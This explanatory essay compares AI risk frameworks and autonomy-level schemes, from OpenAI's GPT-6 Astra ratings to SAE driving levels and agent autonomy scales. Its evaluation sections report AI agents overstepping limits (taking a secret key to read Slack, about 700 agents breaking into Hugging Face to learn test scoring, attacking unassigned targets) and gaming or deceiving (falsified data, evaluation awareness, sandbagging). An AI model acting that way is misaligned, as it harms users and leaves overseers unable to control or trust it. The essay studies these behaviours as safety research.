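The 2025 framework treats good alignment as a possible safeguard. To show that misalignment would not lead to severe harm, OpenAI could argue that the model had good values, that it reliably followed instructions, that monitoring would stop it in time, or that it had no access to anything it could damage. One of these arguments could be enough for a given route to harm. A model with a bad propensity could therefore be acceptable if it was well confined, and no rating would record the propensity.

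### GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and rated it Critical for cybersecurity. It had rated the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, High. By these ratings alone, Astra would seem to be the more dangerous model. The figures below come from OpenAI's system card, except the refusal rates, which come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

| Property | Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
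|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability | Challenges solved in tests by the security company Irregular | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Biological capability | Score on SecureBio's test of knowledge about human pathogens | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| Resistance to misuse | Refusals when testers tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Resistance to hijacking | Estimated success rate of malicious instructions hidden in other content, over 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
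| Propensity to exceed instructions | Flags for serious misaligned behaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Propensity to cause unintended harm | Bad outcomes in workplace tests, without extra instructions on when to ask permission | 18.8% | 3.4% |

Astra was much more capable than Sol at cyberattacks, but it was harder to misuse and behaved better, so neither model was safer in every respect. OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor. Even the two capabilities did not rise together, since Astra's cyber results were more than double Sol's but its score on the pathogen test was slightly lower.

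The evidence for the Critical rating included long tests on real software. Experts at OpenAI told Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser, without technical hints. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In Irregular's tests, Astra broke into browsers, phones and cloud databases, but not into any fully hardened target.

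The definition of Critical had also become easier to meet. In 2023, one of the two ways to reach it was to find and exploit flaws of every severity "across all software projects", which the 2025 version changed to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Astra's published results fall well short of the older wording. Astra might still have qualified under the 2023 definition by devising and executing new kinds of attack, since that route stayed the same, but its Critical rating does not show that it met the earlier definition.

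The coding simulation is the best direct comparison of how the two models behaved. OpenAI took old tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had both models redo the last step of each conversation, while another AI model simulated the results of their actions. A monitor graded misbehaviour from 0 to 4, with 3 for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, someone asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

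If both models were equally prone to such behaviour, a split as uneven as 73 to 34 would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. Astra did better overall, but it received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. Neither model received a grade 4, the grade for actions in a broader misaligned plan.

The risk from Astra's misbehaviour may not have fallen, even though Astra behaved better. Serious flags fell by a factor of about 2.1, but the expected damage still rose if Astra's greater skill increased the average damage per incident by more than that factor. Anthropic faced the same problem with Claude Mythos Preview. The grades don't show whether the risk fell, because deleting someone's cloud data and disabling a monitoring system can both be grade 3.

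### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of problems that require turning known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI, the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse cyber tasks so that it could measure their abilities. METR, which investigated the incident, found that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

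OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) put Sol at High, gave no rating for the unreleased model, and said that Astra was not involved in what OpenAI called an "unprecedented cyber incident". Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated Critical, so the unreleased model had either been rated lower or not been rated. Models without a Critical designation had therefore caused the incident.

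This alone does not show that Sol was more dangerous than Astra, because Astra may not have had the same opportunity. A later test gives a better comparison. OpenAI chose some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second, easier target in the surrounding system. The models were not supposed to attack this second target. Without its production safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match this test, but warns that two planted targets provide limited evidence about other situations.

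The incident also exposed a gap that a more accurate rating of Sol's abilities might not have closed. At High, the framework required safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, but the break-in happened during an evaluation. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents and its most advanced training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. It believes its production safeguards would have prevented the attack, but testers may have to remove some of those safeguards to find out how well a model can hack.

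Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

### Beyond the framework

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. Fortune (2026) reports that the framework committed the company to a pause at that level, and that the pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped any AI development over safety. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run until August 28. Smaller training runs continued under stricter controls. It is hard to tell how much the threshold and the break-in each contributed to the pause, because the two came within weeks of each other.

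OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains why the company wanted an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". More capable models are riskier to train and test inside the company, before anyone decides whether to release them. OpenAI now asks for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. For models at least as capable as Sol, it also monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. An Astra model has to pass alignment tests before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. Capability still determines which models get the strictest treatment, but a capable model can now also fail because of its behaviour.

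GPT-6.1 Astra failed in this way. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal, Reuters' source for the story, reported that it showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating but held back the next version because of poor alignment, a decision nobody could have predicted from the capability ratings.

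GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November and reached High for self-improvement, which GPT-6 Astra had not. Some of the changes before its release concerned misuse, including the better refusals that SecureBio saw in its biology tests. It is less clear what had improved in its alignment. Its reports on its own work were less candid than GPT-6 Astra's, so OpenAI's standard evidently did not require improvement on every measure. Because the framework has no threshold for alignment, outsiders cannot use it to work out how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short or how much its successor had to improve.

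OpenAI promised in August to revise the framework. In the 2025 version, the company had said that it expected to do so before any model reached Critical, but the Astra system card still used the 2025 definition of that level. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra using the same three categories and two thresholds, so if it has revised the framework since August, it has kept that structure. The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and does not replace the earlier framework. It covers harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped a year earlier.

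### Why the thresholds measure ability

Google DeepMind also sets thresholds by domain in its Frontier Safety Framework, and calls them critical capability levels. The September 2025 version covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. It added manipulation five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion, which shows how much a profile depends on the choice of dimensions. Its exploratory approach to misalignment was based on "instrumental reasoning", meaning a model's ability to understand its situation well enough, and act stealthily enough, to undermine human control. A model could have this ability too without ever using it.

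Both companies have a good reason to prefer abilities, which are easier to demonstrate than propensities. A single success can show that a model is able to do something, as when Astra broke into the browser. A propensity is a rate, and it takes many tests to show that a rate is low. To give a tester 95% confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, a model would have to complete about 30,000 tasks without misbehaving once. A model that misbehaves in exactly 1 in 10,000 tasks has about a 5% chance of passing that test (0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05). Even very low rates matter when a model is widely used. Astra's 34 serious flags amount to 0.063% of tasks, which would be about 630 in a million tasks of the same kind.

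Propensity also depends heavily on the situation. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). Because the rate changed with the wording, neither figure is obviously the model's "real" propensity.

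A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across Apollo's tests at one of the higher reasoning settings, Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. The problem was milder in OpenAI's coding simulation, where Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

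Capability thresholds also give some warning. OpenAI could strengthen its safeguards in the four weeks between its first announcement about Astra and the release, without predicting how often the model would misbehave. If it had waited for a reliable measure of that propensity, the model might have caused harm first.

But ability is harder to measure than this defence suggests, because test results also depend on what a model is willing to do. On one multiple-choice test about making biological weapons, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. Many of its answers were refusals. To be cautious, OpenAI counted these as correct, which raised the score to 90%. The true figure could be anywhere between the two, so it could be above or below 80%. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which is called sandbagging. And the break-in at Hugging Face happened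 during a test of ability, so developers can't always measure abilities before any harm occurs.

OpenAI's rule that a tracked danger must be measurable keeps the thresholds usable, but it excludes some of the dangers that are hardest to rule out. The 2025 framework defines both sandbagging and undermining safeguards as matters of "ability and propensity" and leaves both among the Research Categories, without thresholds. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a developer can act on a propensity before it can measure that propensity precisely. OpenAI has not yet published a standard that would let others check such a decision.

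## Levels of driving automation

Carmakers rate driving features on a single scale from 0 to 5. SAE International, an association of engineers, first published the scale in January 2014, and some designers of autonomy levels for AI agents have borrowed from it. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), is usually called J3016. The scale openly merges two dimensions that can vary separately.

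### Four questions, six levels

A manufacturer determines a feature's level by asking who does what while the feature is on. The table gives the answers for each level.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who takes over on failure | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, human does the other | Human | Human | Limited |
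| 2 | System | Human | Human | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Human | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could cope |

Someone using a Level 3 feature doesn't have to watch the road, but must take over when the car signals them to, or when there is an obvious failure, such as a burst tyre. At Level 4, the car must bring itself to a safe stop if nobody takes over.

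The last column concerns the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a feature is designed to work. These include the type of road, speed, weather, place and time of day. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph.

The question about steering and speed control has three possible answers (the system does neither, one or both), and the other three questions have two each, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. The scale uses six of them, and most of the others would make little sense. For example, a system that can't steer can't take over after a failure. A single level therefore loses little information about the human's role.

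SAE International calls a system's role in driving "orthogonal" to the conditions it is designed for, known as its operational design domain (ODD), but "collapses these two axes into a single set of levels" for simplicity. SAE largely adopted its levels from a 2013 report by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute on the legal consequences of automation, but added Level 5. Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in its conditions, so the top step of the scale measures something different from the steps below it. SAE says an accurate description of a feature must give both its level and its ODD, which amounts to a short profile.

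### Whether a higher number is better

SAE International denies that Level 4 is "better" than Level 3 or Level 2. It describes the levels as nominal, meaning that the numbers are only labels. That description goes a little too far, because the system takes on more of the driving at each step up to Level 4. The levels rank how much the human has to do, but not quality or safety.

The levels also provide almost no assurance (evidence that a feature does what its maker claims). Manufacturers assign a level according to what they designed the feature to do, and SAE thinks no set of tests could conclusively settle which level is correct. A Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 when a test driver is at the wheel, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still expected to take over. Two cars could even run identical software at different levels, if one maker told its customers to watch the road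 and the other told them they didn't have to.

SAE also rules out fractional levels, but marketers use them anyway. Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026) recalls Chinese claims of "L2.5" and "L2.9", which nobody was required to verify. The Next Web's *SAE's vehicle automation classification system is bunk* quotes a complaint that no central source defines "L2+". These labels seem meant to advertise a wider range of conditions or less work for the driver's hands, differences that SAE levels don't capture.

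Robohub's *NHTSA/SAE's levels of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* (2018) argues that the levels encouraged an attitude to Level 2 systems that played a small part in fatal Tesla crashes. That effect would be very hard to separate from the influence of advertising or the product's name.

### Three systems in 2026

Mercedes' MB.Drive Assist Pro is a Level 2 system. Langness (2026) tried it in San Francisco and reports in *Mercedes Finally Let Us Drive Its Answer To Tesla FSD* that it is meant to drive from door to door once the user enters a destination. The Level 3 version of the Arcfox Alpha S is one of the first two Level 3 cars that China approved, and China Daily's *China grants first ever L3 autonomous driving approvals* gives its limits. Waymo's Level 4 robotaxis served 14 cities by September, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to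 3 major US cities*.

| System | Level | What the human must do | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| MB.Drive Assist Pro | 2 | Watch the road throughout | City streets and larger roads, door to door |
| Arcfox Alpha S | 3 | Take over when asked | A single lane of certain Beijing expressways, up to 80 km/h |
| Waymo | 4 | Nothing | Service areas in 14 US cities, with freeways in only some |

Ranked from the widest range of conditions to the narrowest, the order is Mercedes, Waymo, Arcfox, so the system with the lowest level comes first and the Level 3 car comes last. This order takes some judgement because neither Waymo's ODD nor the Arcfox's contains the other. Waymo doesn't serve Beijing's expressways, and the Arcfox can't drive itself down a side street.

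A Level 2 feature can work almost anywhere because a human covers for its mistakes. King (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, was impressed that drivers could nudge the Mercedes through situations that other systems would handle badly. A Level 3 or 4 feature must handle nearly everything in its ODD by itself, so its maker has an incentive to keep the ODD small. A higher level therefore tends to come with a narrower range, which is the worst case for a scheme that merges the two.

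The ODD can also change while the level stays the same. Waymo's service remained Level 4 throughout the following changes in 2026. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that the company stopped using freeways in May, after several of its cars drove into sections closed for construction, and began to return in July. In August, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) said that freeways in Dallas were not yet open to riders. In October, the company announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

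A higher level of automation is not necessarily a greater technical achievement. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades. A Level 3 car designed for open roads and bad weather needs far more ability than these shuttles.

German carmakers have recently moved from Level 3 systems back to Level 2. BMW's Level 3 system worked in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h and let the driver answer emails or watch videos. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) explains that the technology was expensive and useful in few situations. The option cost about €6,000, and its Level 2 replacement costs roughly €1,450, according to Particle.news' *BMW Drops Level 3 on 7 Series Facelift*. The replacement works at up to 130 km/h, but the driver has to watch the road. Neither system is better in every respect,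 and BMW cited weak demand for the Level 3 one. Mercedes made a similar choice for the 2026 S-Class in the United States, though WardsAuto reports that it is developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph.

### Handing control back

Level 3 works only if people who have stopped watching the road can start driving again at short notice. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph and occasionally asked them to take back control. They took a median of 4.6 seconds (range 2.0 to 25.7) when they had nothing else to do, and 6.1 seconds (range 3.2 to 21.0) when they had been reading. At 70 mph, a car travels about 190 metres in 6.1 seconds and about 660 metres in 21.

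The longest take-over times make the danger seem greater than it is, because those drivers faced no emergency and could take as long as they liked. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road.

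A driver who takes over quickly from the automation may still drive badly. In *"Take Over!"*, Gold and colleagues (2013) warned drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Those with five seconds acted sooner but generally drove worse. In another simulator study, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering. Simulators cannot reproduce the fear of a real crash or the boredom of repeated uneventful commutes, so these figures are only a rough guide to behaviour on the road.

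Level 3 features also differ in what they do if nobody takes over. SAE International allows a Level 3 feature to stop the car safely in some circumstances but doesn't require it. The stricter United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond, after which the car may begin to stop by itself.

Another weakness of Level 2 is that people are bad at supervising a machine that rarely fails. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), 76 people supervised a very reliable system on a test track for about 30 minutes. The car then failed to avoid an object in its path, and 21 people (28%) hit the object even though they were looking at it. Some had evidently come to expect the car to avoid it.

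A Level 4 car does not rely on a human to take over. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of the company's driverless trips with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. Waymo chooses where its cars drive, and the comparison can only partly adjust for that, but a gap this large is hard to explain by the choice of roads alone.

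The risk from human inattention therefore seems to be greatest in the middle of the scale. SAE notes that systems for monitoring the user are mainly useful at Levels 2 and 3. Makers of Level 3 cars have kept the risk down mostly by restricting the ODD, which the level doesn't show. TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) describes a car that would go twice as fast as BMW's old system allowed, though both systems are Level 3. At twice the speed, a car travels twice as far while its driver reacts and has four times the kinetic energy for the same mass.

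### Scales that separate the functions

Long before SAE's scheme, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described ten levels of automation in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 4, in the version that later researchers use, the computer suggests one option. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it. At level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the human. The scale measures different things at different points. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer offers, and levels 7 to 9 differ in how much it tells the human afterwards.

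The best-known alternative to a single scale, *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), rates four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A collision warning, for example, rates high on the first two but doesn't perform the last. It doesn't raise a car's level on SAE's scale, where a car with an excellent warning system and automatic emergency braking can still be Level 0.

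Evidence suggests that this separation is useful. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments and found that more automation generally improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, a boundary that a single level would have hidden. The four-function model became standard in human factors research, but regulators did not adopt it for cars.

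Starting in 2003, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked with military and other agencies on Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). The framework rates the complexity of a system's mission, the difficulty of its environment and its independence from humans. An airport shuttle would score high on independence and low on the other two, which would distinguish it from a robotaxi. ALFUS also had a summary scale from 0 to 10, which again required a rule for combining the ratings. It influenced research and military development, but it requires assessors to score many separate measures, and it never became a common basis for regulation.

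The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wanted to drop levels altogether. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), it argued that levels direct attention to the computer instead of its collaboration with people. Levels also imply that a machine has one fixed degree of autonomy, when a drone might fly itself while its crew chooses the target, and this division of work might change during a mission. The board recommended that designers ask which people or machines should make each decision, how that changes over time, and what trade-offs each choice involves. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued later that year, uses named categories based on the operator's role instead of numbered levels. The board's framework didn't become widely used outside defence.

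### Why regulators kept the levels

Traffic law has to specify who is driving, and SAE's levels come very close to doing that. Level 3 is the first level at which a person may stop watching the road. US regulators use the same boundary in their crash-reporting rules, which treat Level 2 systems separately from Levels 3 to 5. The scheme descends from a report on legal consequences, which probably helped make it suitable for legal use. The four-function model would give a designer more information, but a police officer or an insurer would still have to convert its ratings into a yes or no on whether the person was driving.

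The levels were also available early. Heavy Duty Trucking called them the de facto global standard after the US Department of Transportation built its policy on them. Each law that uses the levels makes them harder to change. China's first mandatory safety standard for automated driving applies to Levels 3 and 4 and takes effect in July 2027, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026).

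Regulators rarely rely on the level alone. China's approvals for the first Level 3 cars limited them to specified roads, a maximum speed and a single lane. The level determined which rules applied, and the permit set the operating conditions. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 doesn't use numbered levels. Its test is whether a car can drive safely and legally with nobody monitoring it, and it separates features that need a "user-in-charge" from those that don't. These are the two legal distinctions that matter most in SAE's scale. Each car's authorisation sets its operating conditions.

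## Autonomy levels for AI agents

SAE can define its levels by how much of the driving the human does, because every driving feature has the same job. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to take actions, such as browsing the web or running code, and the same agent can have jobs as different as booking a restaurant and repairing a database. Anyone who proposes autonomy levels for agents therefore has to decide what autonomy means, and existing proposals define it differently.

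### Four meanings of autonomy

Some scales measure the range of tasks that a system can do alone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt SAE's levels so that they run from a system that does a single task by itself to one that does everything by itself. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, instead define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. They note that in robotics the word usually refers to how long a machine can run without a human operator. The scale in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* depends partly on what an agent may act on. At level 0 it only answers prompts, at level 3 it has authority over external actions for long periods, and at level 4 it can acquire resources or change its own deployment.

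These meanings can conflict. An agent whose only tool is a calculator might run all day unsupervised, while an agent with dozens of tools might often stop to ask for advice. Feng and colleagues use this contrast to distinguish autonomy from "agency", which depends on the agent's tools. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) rates each on its own five-level scale, for use in regulated settings.

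Even scales that seem to measure the same thing are hard to match up. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents and required at least "intermediate autonomy" on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale for inclusion. Such an agent does most tasks alone and needs a person only for critical decisions. The index treats this as equivalent to Feng's second level, at which the user and the agent share the planning and the work. The description of intermediate autonomy sounds closer to Feng's third or fourth level, although Feng is an author of both the index and the paper that sets out those levels.

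### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define their five levels by the user's role. They illustrate each level with the same model, the same tools and the same request for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

| Level | User's role | Division of work | What the agent does in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | User plans and directs, agent helps on request | Suggests search terms and completes the user's code |
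| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | Summarises reports while the user analyses data |
| L3 | Consultant | Agent leads, user gives feedback | Proposes a plan and asks which literature to explore further |
| L4 | Approver | Agent works alone unless it is blocked or needs approval for something important | Asks for a password and confirms the report's format |
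| L5 | Observer | User can only watch or switch the agent off | Delivers a finished report |

Only the user's role changes in the example, so Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a highly capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a less capable one work alone on simple tasks. Supervision therefore doesn't have to decrease as models become more capable.

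An agent at a higher autonomy level is not always more dangerous. An L4 agent that holds its user's passwords, and asks for approval so often that the user stops reading the requests, can do more harm than an L5 agent confined to a simulation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at higher ones. That is a reasonable default for agents with the same tools, but a rule based on autonomy alone would apply the strictest controls even to a calculator that runs unattended.

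Feng and colleagues also propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. But the level can be a poor guide to risk. In one of their own examples, an L5 agent that can earn money by itself is about as risky as an L4 agent that can do so after one click of approval.

The proposed way to determine an agent's level is to test it first without help. If it succeeds often enough, it is L5. If it fails, the tester starts granting approvals, then gives advice, and so on until the agent passes. But this measures how much help an agent needs, whereas the levels are defined by how much human involvement its developer designed it to have. A weak agent could get a low level because it needs constant help, even if its developer intends to run it unattended. The test therefore makes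 the level depend on capability, which the scale was meant to exclude.

### A profile in place of a level

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. The table gives three of the scales.

| Rating | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | No goal | Can't do any task |
| 1 | Does one task alone | One goal, pursued directly | One task, such as a single game |
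| 2 | Does several tasks, with a person ready to take over | One goal that takes a more complex series of actions | A family of tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Does most tasks, with a person's input on critical decisions | A goal that it breaks into subgoals | Several different kinds of task |
| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances | Many subgoals that it must balance and put in order | Most kinds of human cognitive task |
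| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Goals that it sets itself | Every human cognitive task |

The fourth dimension, efficacy, is the power to affect the environment. An agent that can only observe gets 0. Otherwise, the rating equals 1, 2 or 3 points for minor, intermediate or comprehensive impact, plus 0, 1 or 2 points for a simulated, mediated or physical environment. "Mediated" means the agent affects the real world only through people. Because efficacy is itself a sum of two ratings, a program in full control of a simulation gets the same 3 as a robot that can barely affect its surroundings. It is unclear how to rate an agent that deletes files or transfers money directly, since its environment is neither simulated nor physical and it doesn't act through people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present these ratings as initial guidance that needs refinement.

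They rate four systems, all now old: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; the original ChatGPT; an early Claude model with tools; and Waymo's driverless car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy, but AlphaGo can't affect anything beyond a Go board. Only three of the six pairs among AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude and Waymo have a clear order. Claude dominates AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and Waymo dominates AlphaGo. Waymo and Claude have no clear order because Waymo has more autonomy and efficacy but less generality.

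Each dimension helps answer a different question for regulators. Autonomy affects how closely people should supervise an agent, from occasional reviews to constant monitoring with a way to override it. Efficacy affects how much harm safety measures must be able to prevent. Goal complexity affects how people can check that an agent is doing what they want. They can compare a summary with one written by a person, but a long plan that trades off several aims is much harder to judge. Generality helps determine whether rules for one industry are enough. A single level might lead regulators to be stricter with Waymo than with ChatGPT-3.5, but it wouldn't show them that Waymo mainly needs road-safety rules while a chatbot needs rules that work in both schools and clinics.

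A profile can also go out of date quickly, because tools can increase a model's efficacy and memory lets it pursue more complex goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore favour regularly reassessing each deployment.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate AI agents at ExxonMobil separately on what they are able to do (C1 to C5) and what the company allows them to do (A1 to A5). The same distinction applies to employees, who may need a manager's approval for work they could easily do alone.

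| Level | Capability (C) | Permission (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns and returns results | Do a small task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help with decisions | Give advice, while people do the work |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete tasks that people define | Carry out a series of steps under supervision |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without supervision of each step |
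| 5 | Runs an entire operation and adapts to changes | Make decisions for the company within its policies |

Reviewers first rate an agent's capability, which sets its maximum permission level, so a C3 agent can't go above A3. They then choose a level at which the risk is acceptable, considering how much harm a failure could do, whether people could reverse it, and who would be accountable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

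One of ExxonMobil's agents repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. When someone asks it to find and fix gaps, one component locates them, another reads the logs to find the cause, and a third starts a repair job. Each component has a capability level of only C3, but together they turn a broad goal into a series of steps, so the reviewers rated the whole system C4. That made autonomy level A4 technically possible. But a misjudged repair could corrupt data that other systems use, perhaps without anyone noticing. ExxonMobil therefore chose A3, which requires a person to monitor the results and approve important actions. It considered A3 safe enough because people can check the agent's output against reliable data and undo its repairs. The company could also lower the agent to A2, where it would only recommend repairs, and would not need to reassess its capability to do so.

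A second system, which advises engineers on oil wells, is C3 but has only A2 permission. If it recommends equipment of the wrong size, nobody can undo the mistake once the equipment is in the well.

The two scales aren't fully independent, because the cap on permission allows only 15 of the 25 combinations. The cap rules out some harmless automation. The unattended calculator would probably be C1, which would limit it to A1, and A1 agents may run only when a person calls them. The order of the two lowest permission levels is also questionable, because an A1 agent may carry out a small task but an A2 agent may only advise.

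A more serious omission is that neither scale rates propensity, which here means whether an agent will stay within its permissions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no permission to do so. ExxonMobil's data agent has some technical protections against exceeding its permissions, such as passing the user's identity through to each tool, limiting how many times the agent can repeat a loop, and keeping a log that can't be altered.

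### Four ratings merged into one tier

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* also separates how capable a system is from who may use it, but then merges several ratings into one tier. Tier 1 systems are for learning, and anyone may download them. Tier 2 systems are for research and development, generally by registered users. Tier 3 systems are available only to vetted organisations. These organisations can't download the weights, and their use is logged.

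Assessors determine which tier each of four axes points to: capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in the system's domain (D), and a combination of intended use and demonstrated safety (S). The system goes in the highest of these tiers:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Four axes with three tiers each give 81 combinations. The rule puts 65 of them in Tier 3, 15 in Tier 2 and one in Tier 1. Making an agent much less autonomous doesn't move it out of Tier 3 if its capability is still rated Tier 3.

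Like any level set by the highest rating, the tier also hides why a system needs restrictions. A simple agent that controls pumps at a waterworks could be in Tier 3 because of its domain, but it needs reliability tests and a manual override far more than it needs vetted customers.

The proposal recovers some of this information after assigning the tier. Systems with better evidence of safety get broader access within their tier, and a separate formula limits access according to all four ratings. Regulators would therefore have to keep the full profile to apply the scheme as written.

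### How much autonomy people grant

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use agents, including its coding agent, Claude Code. One measure is the length of a turn, which lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But turn length at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat.

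Anthropic notes that this growth was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. It infers that the growth came not only from more capable models but also from users learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks. The smooth growth supports this inference but doesn't prove it, because people may need weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would smooth out any jump.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experience seems to have led people to grant more autonomy, although more experienced users may also have had different tasks.

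Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. They had stopped approving each action in advance and stepped in when something went wrong. This behavior doesn't fit neatly into any of Feng's roles. Someone who approves nothing in advance resembles an observer, except that an observer can't redirect the agent.

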